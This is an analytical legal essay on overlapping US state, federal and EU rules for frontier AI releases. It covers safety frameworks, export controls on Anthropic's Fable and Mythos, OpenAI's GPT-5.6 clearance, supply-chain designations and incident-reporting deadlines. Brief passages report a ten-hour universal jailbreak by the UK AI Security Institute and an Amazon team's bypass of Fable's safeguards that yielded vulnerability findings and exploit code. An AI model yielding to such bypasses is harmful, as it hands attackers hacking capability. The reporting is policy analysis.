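The conflict over staff review begins on 1 June, when the developer adopts version 2, regardless of Birch's approval or the publication deadline. SB 53 requires a framework that applies to the developer's frontier models and makes no exception for models already on the market. From 1 June, the developer breaks either Alder's approval condition or its own framework for as long as it offers Alder.

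The developer could have prevented this conflict by including a sentence in version 2 that kept Alder under the old review until the agency agreed to a change. If it notices the problem only on 10 June, it can add the sentence then and has until 10 July to publish it, but it will already have been in breach of one rule or the other for nine days. It could instead ask the agency to vary Alder's condition. Under the reasoning in *Mensing*, a pending request would not make the two duties compatible, so if the agency replied on 20 July, the developer would have been exposed for seven weeks. Version 2 would also have avoided the conflict if it had added the AI reviewer without excluding staff, because the developer could then have used both on Alder.

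In September, the developer has to test for the same ability twice. The transparency report for the modified Alder must summarise the assessments made under the developer's framework, which now uses the new biology test, but Alder's approval still requires the old one. Neither test's result satisfies the rule that requires the other.

A developer with ten approved models could have to maintain several generations of safeguards and tests. The agency could avoid some of this by stating the result it wants, such as a maximum share of dangerous conversations that go undetected, and leaving the method to the developer. It could also tie the approval condition to the latest version of the framework. That would be convenient for the developer, but it would also let the developer loosen the condition by editing the framework. The agency would then need advance notice of each revision and the power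 to object.

### Conditions that require secrecy

Governments may want to keep some test results secret because detailed accounts of a model's capabilities would help attackers, but a developer may have promised in its framework to publish those results. California law addresses part of this problem by letting developers redact the documents they publish under the relevant section. They may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, their cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with any federal or state law. The developer must describe the character of each redaction and the reason for it, as far as the underlying concern allows, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

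For a transparency report, the redaction clause usually lets the developer meet both obligations by publishing the report without the secret results and giving a general reason for removing them. It is less clear whether the clause applies when the developer has promised more than the statute demands, such as a full technical paper on every test. Read narrowly, the clause covers only the framework and the transparency report. The better argument for the developer is that the section also requires it to comply with its framework, so a paper promised there is a document published "to comply with this section". A developer does not need that argument if it copies the redaction clause into its framework.

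A developer can rely on the federal-law ground for redaction if a binding federal order requires secrecy, but probably not if the requirement comes from a confidentiality term in a voluntary testing agreement. It would then have to show that the redaction was necessary for another permitted reason, such as national security. Even if the redaction is lawful, a developer that removes one alarming result and presents the remaining tests as evidence that the model is safe may have made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

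Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The redaction clause does not cover these summaries, because it applies to documents that a developer publishes. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. But a federal condition that barred the developer from disclosing their content to anyone, including state officials, would still conflict with the duty to send them. Delay might help for a while, because the developer can replace the usual three-month interval with another reasonable schedule. After that, the outcome would depend on whether the condition had the force of federal law and so displaced the state duty.

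### Whether a limited release is a deployment

A government may let a developer release a model only to selected users, as happened with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in 2026. California requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new model, so the developer needs to know whether a limited release counts as deployment. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis defines deployment as giving a third party access to use, change or copy the model, or to build it into other software. This definition does not require a release to the general public. The enacted law and the FRONTIER Act both exclude access given primarily to develop or evaluate the model.

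The purpose of access therefore matters more than the number of users. If only government testers and an outside laboratory receive the model, the developer has not deployed it. If 20 banks receive it to search their own systems for weaknesses, they are using it, and the report is due by the time the first bank gets access. Cases with mixed purposes are harder. If a hospital tries the model on real records for a month and sends the developer a list of errors, the hospital and the developer could describe the primary purpose differently.

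Even when the report is clearly due, the developer must decide what to include. The report must give the model's release date, but the section does not specify whether that means the first limited access or the later general release. The report must also state any generally applicable restrictions on use, which may include the restriction the government imposed. A developer can avoid most of the uncertainty and comply with both sets of rules by publishing at first access, giving both dates and redacting what the government has lawfully ordered it to withhold. Waiting for general release is riskier, because a court might later find that deployment began weeks earlier.

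Under SB 53, a developer that later widens access to a model needs a second report only if it has substantially modified the model, and it must explain in its framework how it decides this. The FRONTIER Act would define a substantial modification partly by how a developer deploys a model, including whether it releases the weights. The same expansion of access could therefore require a new report under the federal bill but not under the developer's existing framework.

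### The FDA's attempt to appraise the company first

Many of these mismatches arise because a framework and an approval condition cover the same question. An agency could try to decide in advance which questions belong to the company's review and which to the product's. The FDA tried this for medical software in its Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2022. US law has the FDA review medical devices product by product, but software companies change their products constantly. The FDA proposed to assess the company first and then ask less about each product.

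Nine companies joined the pilot, including Apple, Fitbit, Roche and Verily. The FDA planned to judge a company on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and a culture of finding problems early. A company that did well would receive a shorter review of each new product, or none if the product posed little risk. In return it would collect data on how the product performed in use. The FDA intended to test the idea by comparing decisions based on the company appraisal and a shortened review with decisions from its ordinary review.

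The FDA had to work within a statute written for products. It ran the trial through De Novo classification, an existing route for new types of low- or moderate-risk device, and few suitable products were available. In its closing report of September 2022, the FDA said it could not make participants supply more information than the law already required. It also could not reserve the benefits for appraised companies, because a De Novo decision creates a category of device that competitors can use too. It concluded that the new approach would require legislation.

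The pilot therefore shows little about whether a good company reliably makes safe products. It does show that a finding about a company cannot shorten the review of its model unless the law governing that review allows it. If Congress creates an approval regime for models, it would have to specify which findings about the company count. Findings on model weight security, incident handling and control of internal use are natural candidates, since the developer manages these in much the same way for every model. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to require monitoring of models during training and evaluation, a duty that would start before any release is approved.

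A company-level review is a poor way to assess a model's dangerous abilities. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.2-Codex fell short of its standard for consistency in cyber operations, while GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three of the company's cybersecurity thresholds. A review of OpenAI completed between the two releases could have been accurate about the company's practices and still missed the change.

In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA a narrower tool, the power to approve a plan for future changes along with a device. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. A model approval could likewise let the developer tighten filters or correct known errors within stated limits. The method depends on predicting what a change will do and agreeing on a test for it, so it would be of little use for retraining meant to give the model abilities that nobody has yet measured.

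### Settled questions in nuclear licensing

US nuclear regulation, by contrast, lets the approval of a product settle issues in a later proceeding about a company's plant. Under the older procedure, a utility obtained a permit, built its reactor and then applied for a licence to operate it. Opponents could still dispute the design at the licensing stage, after the utility had spent most of the money. In 1989 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted an alternative in Part 52 of its regulations. The NRC certifies a standard reactor design through a public rulemaking, and a utility can then apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor of that design at a particular site.

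Section 52.63 made the certification largely final. When deciding on a combined licence, the NRC had to treat matters settled in the certification as resolved. It could change the certified design only on listed grounds, such as adequate protection of the public, compliance with the rules in force at certification, or correcting a material error. The licence proceeding covered the remaining matters, including the site, the operating programmes and the utility's technical and financial qualifications. Once the plant was nearly complete, opponents could get another hearing only by showing that the plant did not or would not meet the acceptance criteria in its licence.

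When the NRC certified designs such as the AP1000, it divided the certified information into tiers. A utility needed the NRC's permission to depart from the most important features, but it could change many lesser details itself after checking them against set safety criteria. Even so, the two AP1000 reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, licensed in 2012, needed well over a hundred licence amendments during construction. Although the design questions had been closed early, other causes led to long delays, and the first reactor entered commercial service only in 2023.

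An AI regulator could borrow the practice of recording which questions a decision settles and what would reopen them. In the Alder example, the agency might have recorded that staff review was adequate for that model, and that the developer could replace that review with any method that detected at least as many dangerous conversations. But finality under Part 52 binds the NRC in its own later proceedings. A federal model approval would not stop California's attorney general from enforcing a framework unless federal law displaced the state duty.

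Reactors are also a poor guide to how long such a finding should last. A certified reactor design changes slowly and under engineering control, but a model can become more capable when its developer connects it to new tools, even if the weights stay the same. A safeguard can also fail as soon as someone finds a way around it. Before the release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the UK AI Security Institute needed only about ten hours of manual testing to develop a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards across many different requests. An approval could safely treat a developer's test methods and results on a given date as settled. But a finding that the safeguards are adequate would have to be limited to a particular combination of weights, tools and filters, and it would have to be reopened if new evidence showed a way around those safeguards.

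## When several agencies regulate the same model release

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could treat a reactor's design as settled because it also made the later decision on the plant. In contrast, no single US agency decides whether a company may release a frontier model. During 2026, several federal bodies influenced releases, each on a different legal basis.

| Body | Basis for its role | What it can do |
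|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce Department | Voluntary agreements with developers | Test models and safeguards, but not block a release |
| Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), Commerce Department | Export Control Reform Act of 2018 | Require a licence for exports, backed by civil and criminal penalties |
| Treasury, National Security Agency (NSA), Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) | Executive order of 2 June 2026 | Run a voluntary process before release |
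| National Cyber Director and science office, White House | The president's authority | Ask a developer to limit a release |
| Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War | Contracts and two procurement statutes | Refuse to buy, and exclude a supplier from certain contracts |
| "Super Intelligence Force" | Presidential announcement of October 2026 | Set deadlines for voluntary commitments |

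Section 3 of the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA 60 days to design the voluntary process. The NSA's director uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners". Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* points out that the order sets no time limit on the trusted-partner stage, so the public may wait longer than 30 days.

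The order does not mention CAISI, although the centre had been testing models since the Biden administration. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that CAISI was told to take down its announcement of new testing agreements. CAISI still did the testing in both of the summer's disputes.

"Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'..." (Washington Examiner, October 2026) reported that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, would lead the task force, the newest body. The president's announcement could not repeal the other agencies' statutory powers.

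### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

The June order states that nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing or preclearance requirement for new models. This stops an agency from citing section 3 as its authority for such a requirement, but it does not ban licensing, because section 5 preserves every power agencies already hold by law. BIS could therefore require a licence under the export statute without contradicting the order's text.

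BIS did so ten days later. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of one underlying model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse for hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government and the UK AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the deployment, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

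On the afternoon of 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone.

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) recounts that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon" and said that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. In his letter, Lutnick cited the related risk that military intelligence users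 in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reported that many less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested could reproduce the one exploit. If so, the technique gave attackers little they did not already have. But the comparison does not show that the next bypass would be equally harmless, and only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using Mythos's hacking abilities. The government published no technical evidence of its own.

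Lutnick eased the restrictions on 26 June by letting a list of approved organisations use Mythos, along with foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

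Lutnick attached terms to the withdrawal. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments. A restriction on two models thus led to commitments that also cover future ones.

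### Whether access to a model is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce has often sent such letters to chip companies about specific customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that one of the rules Lutnick cited concerns military-intelligence users from a defined set of countries, but his order covered foreign nationals from all countries.

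It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. Under US rules, a company that releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States has exported it to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably qualify, but an ordinary user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the weights stay on the developer's servers. In 2016 BIS explained that "potential access" to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Rozenshtein adds that in January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered it.

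The government could reply that access may eventually transfer some of the technology, because foreign laboratories can question a model on a huge scale and train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. But software users can also reconstruct source code from a finished program with enough effort, and the export rules do not treat giving the finished program to a foreigner in the United States as a release.

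The other reply is that a model's answer may itself be controlled technology if it contains information needed to develop a controlled item, such as software for a cyberattack. That argument could support controls on dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. The government therefore has a fairly strong case for controlling weights but a weak one for controlling all use of a model.

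A legal technology company challenged the directive in court on 23 June. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later, which makes a ruling on the theory less likely. The threat of controls is still useful to the government. In July, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee that the bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if its developer did not follow the June order's voluntary pathway (S&P Global, 2026).

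### GPT-5.6 and the value of one agency's clearance

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Fable was still offline. The National Cyber Director's office and the White House science office asked it to limit the first release to government-approved partners, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 24 June and wanted to be sure every relevant part of the government had tested and approved it. Two days later OpenAI began a preview for a small group of partners. It said it was doing so at the government's request and that such a process should not become the long-term default.

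CAISI then ran further tests, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026) reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was also involved in the talks. GPT-5.6 became public on 9 July. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) quoted a source who said the administration had given a "green light" and a White House official who replied that "no such permission is required or granted". The official was right about the law, since no statute required OpenAI to wait. But OpenAI had good reason to wait, because it had just watched Commerce take a competitor's model off the market.

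Anthropic's experience suggests that clearance from one part of the government gives a developer little protection from another. If the Reuters source is right, officials approved Fable and Commerce stopped it three days after launch. Anthropic lost out because it had relied on the approval. The two decisions did not conflict under the set test, since Anthropic could obey everyone by withdrawing the model.

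New evidence of a bypass can justify reopening a clearance, but it is hard to decide who may reopen it and how. Kessler said the 12 June letter did not go through interagency review. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but BIS can send an "is informed" letter without their formal approval. BIS can therefore stop a model with less consultation than it would need to license one.

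A test result still has some value to the developer as evidence. When a member of Congress asked Kessler whether BIS had done its own analysis of Fable, he pointed to CAISI as the part of Commerce that assesses models. OpenAI's clearance was probably worth more than a test result alone, since Lutnick oversees both CAISI and BIS and took part in the talks. But he could have changed his mind, and the June order gives developers no right they could enforce in court after completing a review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) adds that nobody knows what happens if the government and the developer still disagree when the 30 days run out.

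Developers also have no public standard to meet. The administration reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. It was still secret three months later, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026). Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the NSA accepts CAISI's results or makes developers duplicate the same hacking tests in a classified setting.

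### Two designations of Anthropic and two courts

The Pentagon has influence over developers as a customer, but it tried to put pressure on Anthropic that went far beyond its own purchasing. In late 2025 it asked Anthropic to let the military use Claude for all lawful purposes. The company refused to drop its contractual limits on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing business with the company and declared it a supply-chain risk.

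Two formal designations followed, both dated 3 March. One relied on section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, which covers the Defense Department's own supply-chain decisions, and the other on section 4713 of title 41, part of a government-wide procurement law. The two statutes have separate routes for judicial review, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts over the same dispute.

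On 27 August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. Its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) held that the section 3252 designation violated the statute and that the government had breached the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism. The government had first argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to models running on military systems, but by the time of the ruling it had retreated from that claim and conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The judge also noted that Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security only days before he called it a threat.

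In April, the Court of Appeals in Washington, DC, refused to suspend the section 4713 designation, and the Pentagon reaffirmed its decision in June. After the California ruling, the government told the appeals judges that the designations were "distinct agency actions" under different statutes, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The court upheld the section 4713 designation on 25 September by two votes to one. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026) that the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood as of mid-November.

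The two courts reached opposite results, but they did not put the Pentagon under conflicting duties. It can obey both by not buying Claude, because the California judge accepted that it may choose its own AI suppliers. For Anthropic, the first victory left a similar label in force under another law. A company designated under two statutes has to win under both, because either designation can stand without the other.

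Neither designation prevents Anthropic from releasing a model to the public. Both apply to the company and concern what the government and its contractors buy. Even within the Defense Department, they do not determine every decision about Anthropic's models. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) cites reports that Anthropic's engineers were helping the NSA, part of the department, use Mythos in cyber operations.

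### Why legislatures share power among agencies

In *Overlapping and Underlapping Jurisdiction in Administrative Law* (2006), Jacob Gersen treats overlapping powers as something a legislature may choose deliberately. Two agencies with the same power compete for influence, which gives each a reason to build expertise. If one drifts away from what the legislature wanted, the other can act. The drawbacks are that work is repeated and that each agency may leave a problem to the other. Gersen contrasts overlap with underlap, where the legislature leaves part of a problem outside every agency's authority. US frontier AI policy has both, since several agencies can examine a model's hacking ability but Congress has given none of them statutory power to approve releases.

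Much overlap arises less deliberately. Jason Marisam (2011), in *Duplicative Delegations*, stresses that Congress can give similar work to several agencies through broad statutes that nobody has reconciled. He also argues that agencies then repeat less work than one might expect, since they have limited budgets and little wish to redo what another has done. His account of how overlap arises fits the American case better than Gersen's, because Congress wrote the export and procurement statutes for other purposes and officials began using them for powerful models when those arrived.

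In *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (2012), Jody Freeman and Jim Rossi set out the tools for managing such overlaps. Agencies can consult each other, sign agreements on who does what, or write joint rules, as the environmental and road safety agencies did for car emissions and fuel economy in 2010. The president can also coordinate them. Freeman and Rossi generally prefer these tools to merging agencies, because a merger may destroy useful expertise and just move the disagreements inside one organisation.

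The strongest form of consultation requires one agency to get another's consent. Lutnick wanted every relevant part of the government to approve GPT-5.6, which resembled such a requirement, though no law imposed it. Consent protects a developer from a later surprise only if it binds the agencies that gave it, and requiring it lets each agency hold up the release. Coordination from the White House depends on officials agreeing about their roles, and in June they did not. The 18 June issue of Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved, while Bessent and his allies thought Cairncross lacked urgency.

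A more modest remedy would be an agreement between BIS, CAISI and the NSA. BIS could promise to consult CAISI before restricting a model that CAISI has tested, and to identify the new evidence that justifies the restriction. In an emergency, BIS could act first and consult within days. Developers could do little to enforce the agreement, because courts seldom let companies sue over such documents, but it would have required BIS and CAISI, both part of Commerce, to compare their views of Fable.

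### A statute that makes one agency yield

Congress can instead decide in advance which agency must defer to the other. Under section 4(b)(1) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cannot enforce the Act over working conditions when another federal agency exercises its own statutory authority over their safety.

Whether another agency displaces OSHA depends on how that agency has used its authority. In *Chao v. Mallard Bay Drilling* (2002), OSHA had cited a company after an explosion killed four people on its drilling barge in Louisiana. The company argued that only the Coast Guard could regulate the vessel. The Coast Guard had rules for such barges on matters like life preservers and fire extinguishers, but none on the drilling hazards OSHA had cited. The Supreme Court held that OSHA could act, because an agency does not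 displace OSHA merely by having authority or by using it on other hazards.

A gap can still open if an agency claims a field and then makes few rules for it. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asserted responsibility for the health and safety of aircraft crews in flight. OSHA did not regulate aircraft cabins for decades, although the FAA had few rules on hazards such as noise or infected blood. The FAA did not accept until 2013 that OSHA's standards on noise, bloodborne infection and hazardous chemicals could protect cabin crew.

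Suppose Congress gave Commerce a general power over dangerous models but made it yield wherever the NSA exercised statutory authority. If the NSA set binding limits on hacking ability, Commerce could no longer regulate that ability but could still regulate biological risks. If the NSA only ran voluntary tests under an executive order, Commerce would not have to yield, and the developer would face both agencies. The outcome would be less clear if the NSA examined a risk and decided that it needed no limit. A federal appeals court suggested in *Southern Pacific Transportation Co. v. Usery* (1976) that a formal decision to leave a hazard unregulated could displace OSHA. Under that approach, if one agency judged a model's risk too optimistically, the other could not step in. Congress could make this less likely by requiring a written decision that names the risk and expires when the model's abilities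 change. Proposals to make one federal power exclusive would go further and remove the second agency altogether.

### How the EU divides authority

The EU has assigned more of these roles in legislation. Article 88 of the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models, and the Commission does so through its AI Office. National market surveillance authorities supervise AI systems, meaning the products that companies build with models. If a recruitment firm uses another company's model to build a tool that ranks job applicants, the AI Office supervises the model and a national authority supervises the tool.

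The division of authority is less clear when one company makes both the model and the system built on it, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Article 75 of the original Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems, without clearly excluding the national authorities. In November 2025, the Commission proposed making the AI Office's competence exclusive in most of these cases, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The version the European Parliament and the Council agreed in May 2026 keeps national authorities in charge in listed fields, including law enforcement, border management and finance.

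Data protection authorities remain outside this arrangement because the AI Act leaves the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) intact. They can stop a service on their own. In March 2023 Italy's authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, said in a December 2024 opinion that unlawful use of personal data in training may also make a model's later use unlawful. So the AI Office could find a provider's risk assessment adequate, and a data protection authority could still restrict the model because of how the provider trained it. They might both ask for the same training data records, but for different purposes.

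European courts have also required authorities to take account of each other's decisions. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice allowed Germany's competition authority to consider whether Meta had broken the GDPR, but required it to consult the responsible data protection authority first. If the data protection authority has already ruled on the same conduct, the competition authority may not depart from that ruling on data protection, but can still draw its own conclusions under competition law. If the data protection authority does not answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue alone. US law gave Anthropic no similar assurance in June that Commerce would consult the officials who had tested Fable, or explain why it disagreed with them.

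## When state, federal and EU rules apply to the same developer

The duty to consult that the Court of Justice imposed in *Meta Platforms* applies between authorities inside the EU. California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission have no such duty to one another, so a developer that all four regulate must reconcile their rules itself.

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
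| Companies covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York | Same as California | Providers of models above 10^25 operations, or that the Commission designates; no revenue threshold |
| Harms that count | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Same | Same | Four named risks, including large-scale manipulation, and others that the provider identifies |
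| Publication | Safety framework; a report on each new model by the day of release | Same | Same report; framework from 2028 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce risk; the full report goes to the AI Office |
| Incident deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a determination or a reasonable belief | 72 hours from a reasonable belief | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days from awareness, depending on the harm |

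All three states also require a developer to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The EU column combines the AI Act with the voluntary Code of Practice. A provider that has not signed the Code must still report serious incidents under Article 55 of the Act, but the deadline is "without undue delay" rather than a fixed number of days (quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*).

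### Coverage, harms and publication

The largest developers fall under all four regimes, so the differences in coverage matter mainly to smaller companies. In the three states, a frontier developer with revenue of $500 million or less must publish a basic report on each new model and report incidents, but the penalty clauses name only large developers. The EU has no such revenue test. The chairs who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have duties for systemic risk. In a statement accompanying the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the 10^25 threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years. Unless the Commission raises the threshold or grants exemptions, a small company could have the EU's heaviest duties without being a frontier developer in any of the three states.

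The state laws define catastrophic risk in the same terms. The harm must come from a model that gives expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The Code covers similar dangers under weapons, cyber offence and loss of control. It adds harmful manipulation, which means using a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, such as risks to fundamental rights. The Code sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. CSIS concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current state law.

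One set of documents can satisfy the publication rules of New York, California and Illinois. The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires a framework that describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" ten matters. California requires a description of how the developer "approaches" the same ten. Gluck thinks the different verb may make no practical difference. Under the text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly, the state's framework duty starts on 1 January 2028. The text sets no later date for the reports on new models, so those are due from 1 January 2027. Illinois also requires the reports' risk summaries in a machine-readable format. A developer could write its framework to New York's standard and add a data file for Illinois.

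The EU's Model Report is much longer, and the AI Office normally receives it without redactions. It must include all evaluation results relevant to the model's systemic risks, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. The developer must also describe in general terms how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The public receives only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. A developer could write the EU report first and extract the state reports from it, but a state report would contain far too little information for the AI Office.

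The regimes also differ on when a developer must report again. The states require a new report when the developer releases a substantially modified version of a model. Under the Code, a signatory must update its Model Report if something materially undermines its reasons for accepting the risk, which can happen when it gives an unchanged model new tools or more computing power for each answer. Connecting a model to a bank's payment system could therefore require an EU update but no state report. The signatory must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. By contrast, a new model that qualifies under the Code as "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one needs a public report in each state but no published EU summary.

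### A theft of model weights, hour by hour

Suppose a large frontier developer has signed the Code and offers a model called Rowan in all three states and the EU. At 09:00 on Monday 1 March 2027, an alarm shows a large data transfer out of the server that stores Rowan's weights. By 15:00 the developer has confirmed from its logs that hackers copied all the weights.

The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and lists the exfiltration of model weights as an example. The five days run from when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved, so the AI Office must have an initial report by Saturday 6 March. The Code specifies "business days" for some other deadlines, so these are presumably calendar days.

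No state report is due yet, because each of the three states treats the theft of weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. The 24-hour rule does not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents that pose an imminent risk, and this theft is not yet a critical safety incident. Under the text of the statutes, a developer that learned the thieves were about to attack a hospital with Rowan would not have to tell any of the three states until someone was hurt.

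At 11:00 on Wednesday, a hospital in Ohio tells the developer that hackers have disabled its systems and that a patient died while being moved elsewhere. Commands recovered from the attack look like Rowan's output, and the hackers are still inside a second hospital. The developer cannot yet prove that the hackers ran the stolen copy, but it now has grounds for a reasonable belief that the theft led to a death. That starts the 72-hour reporting periods in New York and Illinois, which end at 11:00 on Saturday. The death in Ohio counts because none of the reporting provisions is limited to harm in the regulator's own territory.

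New York's wording leaves some doubt about the deadline. A developer must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred "or" within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. A court would probably enforce the earlier deadline. A developer could argue that meeting either one is enough, but it could then wait for proof, and the reference to reasonable belief would have almost no effect. Illinois avoids the problem by mentioning only reasonable belief.

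Investigators confirm at 17:00 on Friday that the hackers used the stolen weights. California's SB 53 requires a report within 15 days of "discovering" the incident, but AGORA's copy of the law does not define that term. The report is due on 18 March if Wednesday's evidence amounted to discovery, or on 20 March if discovery requires confirmation.

The 24-hour rule also depends on what the developer "discovers", even in New York and Illinois. A strict reading would give the developer until 17:00 on Saturday, six hours after the ordinary deadline in those two states. That makes little sense for a rule about emergencies, so the developer should count from Wednesday morning. All three states accept disclosure to any authority appropriate to the incident, including a law enforcement agency with jurisdiction. One call to the FBI would probably satisfy the 24-hour rule in all three, but the developer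 should not assume that it replaces the written reports.

| Recipient | Period starts | Report due | Required content |
|---|---|---|---|
| An appropriate authority, such as the FBI (all three states) | Wednesday 3 March, 11:00, on the cautious reading | Thursday 4 March, 11:00 | None specified |
| New York: office in the Department of Financial Services | Wednesday 3 March, 11:00 | Saturday 6 March, 11:00 | Date, reasons the incident qualifies, short plain statement, whether it involved internal use |
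| Illinois: Emergency Management Agency and Attorney General | Wednesday 3 March, 11:00 | Saturday 6 March, 11:00 | Same as New York |
| EU AI Office, for the theft | Monday 1 March | Saturday 6 March | Dates, harm and victims, chain of events, model, material on the model's role, response, recommendations to authorities |
| EU AI Office, for the death | Wednesday 3 March | Saturday 13 March | Same as for the theft |
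| California: Office of Emergency Services | Wednesday 3 or Friday 5 March | 18 or 20 March | Same as New York |

The EU reports may also have to go to national authorities. If the attack had caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the Code would have allowed only two days, until Friday 5 March.

EU rules may not require the developer to report Monday's theft, despite the five-day deadline. Article 3 of the AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property, or a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights. The theft of weights is not on that list, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over other interpretations. There is also doubt because the deadline applies where a model's involvement "led to" a breach, whereas here the hackers stole the model itself. However, the glossary's definition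 of exfiltration includes a transfer by an unauthorised person, so the drafters evidently meant ordinary theft to count. A signatory that relied on the Act's definition and did not report a theft would be taking a considerable risk.

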